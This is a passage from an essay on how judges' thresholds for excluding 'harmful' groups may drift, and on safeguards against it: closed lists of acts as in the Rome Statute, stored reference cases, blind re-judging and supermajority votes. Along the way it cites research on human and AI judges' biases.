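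Nobody seems to have tried this test on people whose threshold has shifted. Researchers could add it to the ethics task by showing participants some of the early proposals at the end, next to the ambiguous ones they had just rejected, and letting them change their answers. Levari's experiment on extending the range comes closest, but he changed the cases people saw while they were judging and did not ask them to reconsider.

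### Caring, forbidding and excluding

Even if the judge is right that locking up teenagers is worse than the founders thought, it doesn't follow that the settlement should lose its share of the future. People can care about a harm, which might mean studying it, helping its victims or trying to persuade those responsible. They can also forbid the practice, or they can exclude the values that permit it, which leaves the group that holds those values with no share.

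Caring about milder harms can do good without restricting anyone's rights. Haslam and colleagues describe research in which people with broader concepts of mental illness had more favourable attitudes towards seeking help, though some of those people may end up with diagnoses and treatment they don't need.

Forbidding something requires a further argument that the ban would prevent enough harm to outweigh its drawbacks. In *As Concepts Creep, Freedoms Retreat*, Blackford (2021) objects to people who skip this argument. He grants that the wish to protect others' feelings is kind, but argues that it has led people to treat more and more opinions as too harmful to tolerate. Someone could agree with him and still think that insults matter and that we should try to avoid them.

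Excluding a group needs an even stronger argument than banning a practice. Suppose a group's use of its share of the resources would be worth 100 units on a scale everyone accepts, not counting one practice that does 3 units of harm. Banning the practice would prevent that harm but leave the group 1 unit worse off, a net gain of 2. Excluding the group would prevent the same harm but lose the 100 units, unless somebody else would use the resources equally well. If research then showed that the practice did 30 units of harm, the case for a ban would be much stronger, but exclusion would still prevent no harm that a ban doesn't.

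This reasoning assumes that a ban would work. A ban wouldn't work for people who want resources only to torture someone, because they would have no other use for their share. It might also fail for a group that nobody can inspect, or one that would break any promise it made. These are good reasons for exclusion, and they depend on what the group wants and whether others can hold it to an agreement. Finding that a practice is somewhat more harmful than the founders thought gives little support to either reason.

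An exclusion rule that applies to "seriously harmful values" makes these questions easy to confuse, because people use the same word, "harmful", to decide who deserves sympathy, what the law should forbid and how to divide resources. If they widen its meaning to help more victims, they may unintentionally exclude more groups. The drafters could reduce this risk by setting separate thresholds for help, prohibition and exclusion. The separation might not last, because law also affects what people regard as normal. Once a society forbids a practice, the few groups that still defend it may look much more extreme than before, and the judges may want to exclude them next.

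### A closed list of acts and the Rome Statute

The drafters could also try to stop the threshold from drifting. Telling judges to be consistent probably won't be enough, since neither an instruction nor the chance of a bonus removed the effect in the dot task. Appointing experienced judges may not be enough either. *How one block of trials influences the next* found no evidence that expertise changed the effects of prevalence on decisions about skin lesions, although its measure of expertise was crude.

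Replacing "serious harm" with a list of forbidden acts would leave the judges less to decide. The Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, does something like this. It limits the court to certain crimes, and Article 22 forbids judges to extend a crime's definition by analogy. Even for those crimes, Article 17 requires the court to turn away any case that is "not of sufficient gravity to justify further action".

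The list isn't completely closed, because the crimes against humanity end with "other inhumane acts of a similar character". In the ICC's *Al Hassan Case* (2020), Al Hassan was accused of crimes committed while armed Islamist groups controlled Timbuktu in 2012 and 2013, including forced marriage as an "other inhumane act". This is horizontal widening, since forced marriage is a serious act of a different kind from those on the list. The case also shows why drafters include such clauses. They had named sexual slavery but not forced marriage, and a fully closed list would have preserved that omission.

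Al Hassan also faced charges of cruel treatment and "outrages upon personal dignity". Both are on the list, but judges still have to decide how bad treatment must be to count as cruel. So even if a list keeps out new kinds of act, judges may gradually apply its entries to milder conduct.

The gravity requirement should help with this, but the War Crimes Research Office at American University (WCRO 2008) pointed out that the statute doesn't define gravity. Al Hassan's lawyers argued that the pre-trial judges had defined his case too broadly and so, in the words of the ICC judgment, "artificially inflated" its gravity. The appeal judges unanimously rejected his appeal. They held that the requirement is meant to exclude only "rather unusual cases", which technically involve a listed crime but don't warrant the court's attention. Judges can't rely on the number of victims alone and have to weigh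 everything relevant in each case, including how the accused committed the crimes, how the crimes affected the victims and whether the motive was discriminatory.

The gravity requirement has kept some cases out. *(In-)Sufficient Gravity of Cases before the International Criminal Court* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2022) discusses the 2010 Israeli raid on a flotilla bound for Gaza, in which ten people died. In 2014 the Prosecutor decided that it was not grave enough to investigate. According to the article, she kept to this position through several requests to reconsider, until the decision became final. So the requirement can have a drawback, because a threshold high enough to exclude minor cases may also exclude killings.

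The requirement probably would not prevent drift if atrocities declined. If massacres disappeared, the "rather unusual cases" would become the usual ones. The court would then have to turn away nearly everything or decide that milder cases were grave enough, and a case-by-case assessment would make the second option easy. We can't tell from the court's record which it would choose, because it has never had a long period with only mild cases. The support for closed lists and gravity requirements as protection against drift therefore rests on argument rather than experiment. A fixed minimum, such as death or permanent injury, would leave less room for drift than "sufficient gravity", but it would miss other serious harms.

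### Stored reference cases

Judges could also read some of the founders' decided cases alongside each new one. This safeguard has more experimental support than a closed list. Extending the range of cases reduced or removed prevalence-induced concept change in Levari's experiment, and in another study, reading about severe trauma narrowed people's concept of trauma. But neither study gave people old verdicts to follow or lasted for years.

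The choice of cases in the library matters. In the earlier illustration of range-frequency theory, where judges weigh range and rank equally, the threshold fell from 5 to 3.5 when only 6% of cases were above 5. The table shows where the threshold would settle if the judges also read stored cases and gave them the same weight as new ones.

| Stored cases read with each new case | Threshold |
|---|---|
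| None | 3.5 |
| One from the founders' original mix | 4.1 |
| Nine from the founders' original mix | 4.8 |
| One from above 5 | 5.1 |
| Two from above 5 | 5.8 |

Cases from the original mix bring the threshold back towards 5 without overshooting, but the judges would spend most of their time reading them. Severe cases work faster but can easily make judges too lenient. If judges read two severe cases for each new case, they would admit conduct that the founders had barred. Anyone who controls the library could therefore move the threshold in either direction without changing the rule.

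AI judges might respond differently from people. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) tested language models that grade material for safety and found that they kept most of their verdicts when given extra context. The models that used relevant context also tended to change their verdicts in response to irrelevant context. On one set of prompts, context improved the performance of one model, GPT-OSS, by 0.09 but slightly reduced that of another, Qwen3. An AI judge that rarely changes its verdicts might resist a change in the mix of cases but also fail to use the founders' library, while one that used the library might be easier to mislead.

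### Re-judging old cases blind

A court could check itself for drift by mixing old cases into its ordinary work, with the names, dates and verdicts removed. Suppose the judges re-decide 100 cases that the founders narrowly admitted and 100 they narrowly excluded. If the judges are merely inconsistent, they should reverse about as many of each kind. If they exclude 30 that the founders admitted and admit only 10 that the founders excluded, their threshold for exclusion has probably fallen.

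Some reversals are bound to happen. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), annotators scored the same texts twice for subjectivity, and their scores differed. One annotator noticed giving lower scores after several highly subjective texts in a row. The researchers suggest that recently read texts may explain some of the differences, and mention similar order effects when people label hate speech. A court should therefore scatter the old cases over many weeks, because if the judges read them in one batch, each case would affect how they judged the next.

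Hiding the old verdicts matters because judges may copy them. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), the AI model GPT-4.1 classified 76% of items correctly when they had no earlier label, but 68% when they came with a wrong one. Warning the model removed the estimated loss of accuracy, but asking it to reason step by step did not. The experiment covered one model and one task, so a warning may not protect other AI judges, let alone human ones.

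Blind re-judging is based on a method that experimenters use to measure changes in people's thresholds, but nobody seems to have tested whether courts would correct themselves after seeing the results. Re-judging works poorly for famous cases, which every judge will recognise, and it takes time away from live disputes. When it finds a difference, the judges still have to decide whether they have drifted or the founders were wrong.

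### A higher bar for widening than for narrowing

A constitution could require a two-thirds vote to add something to the exclusion rule but only a simple majority to remove it, because a mistaken exclusion may be permanent and the excluded group may have no vote to reverse it. By contrast, when member states can't reach consensus, Article 121 of the Rome Statute requires a two-thirds majority to adopt an amendment, whether it would widen or narrow the list of crimes.

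Requiring a supermajority would slow voters who widen the rule in stages. In the earlier example, where each group votes to exclude any group worse than itself, a simple majority halved the threshold at every vote. If exclusion needed two-thirds of the votes, the threshold would keep falling, but substantially more slowly, from 10 to about 6.7, then 4.4, then 3.

A supermajority requirement is useful mainly when people disagree. It offers less protection against prevalence-induced concept change, because everyone in a peaceful society sees a similar mix of cases. If their thresholds all fall together, nine-tenths of them may vote for a wider rule as readily as half. While they are alive, older judges who remember worse times might provide some disagreement.

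Making narrowing easier also has a drawback. After an outbreak of atrocities, people may come to see cruelty as normal, and a bare majority could then remove protections that victims need. No experiment has compared voting rules in a group whose concepts were changing, so the case for this safeguard is entirely theoretical.

### The founders' blind spots

Each of these safeguards gives some authority to the people who wrote the rule, who will have been wrong about something. A closed list leaves out victims they didn't recognise. Judges trained on a library of old cases learn to overlook those victims too. In blind re-judging, growing concern for them would look like drift, and a supermajority requirement would let a minority block their protection. If people in 1900 had written an exclusion rule for the whole future, it probably wouldn't have mentioned factory farms or digital minds.

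The drafters could reduce this drawback by making it easier to add new kinds of victim or injury than to lower the required severity for harms already on the list. The laboratory effect shifts where people draw the line on a single scale, so the severity requirement most needs protection against drift. A group that wanted to add digital minds would have to show that such minds can suffer, and evidence of that would be relevant however common or rare massacres had become.

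However, founders can also misjudge severity. Some might regard beating a child as ordinary discipline, even though they knew that children feel pain and had included them in the rule from the start. A later judge who objected would be asking for a lower threshold, which the safeguards are designed to resist. She could still ask for a ban on the beatings without asking for the group to lose its share. If exclusion were the only penalty available, the choice would be between tolerating the beatings and taking away the group's share.
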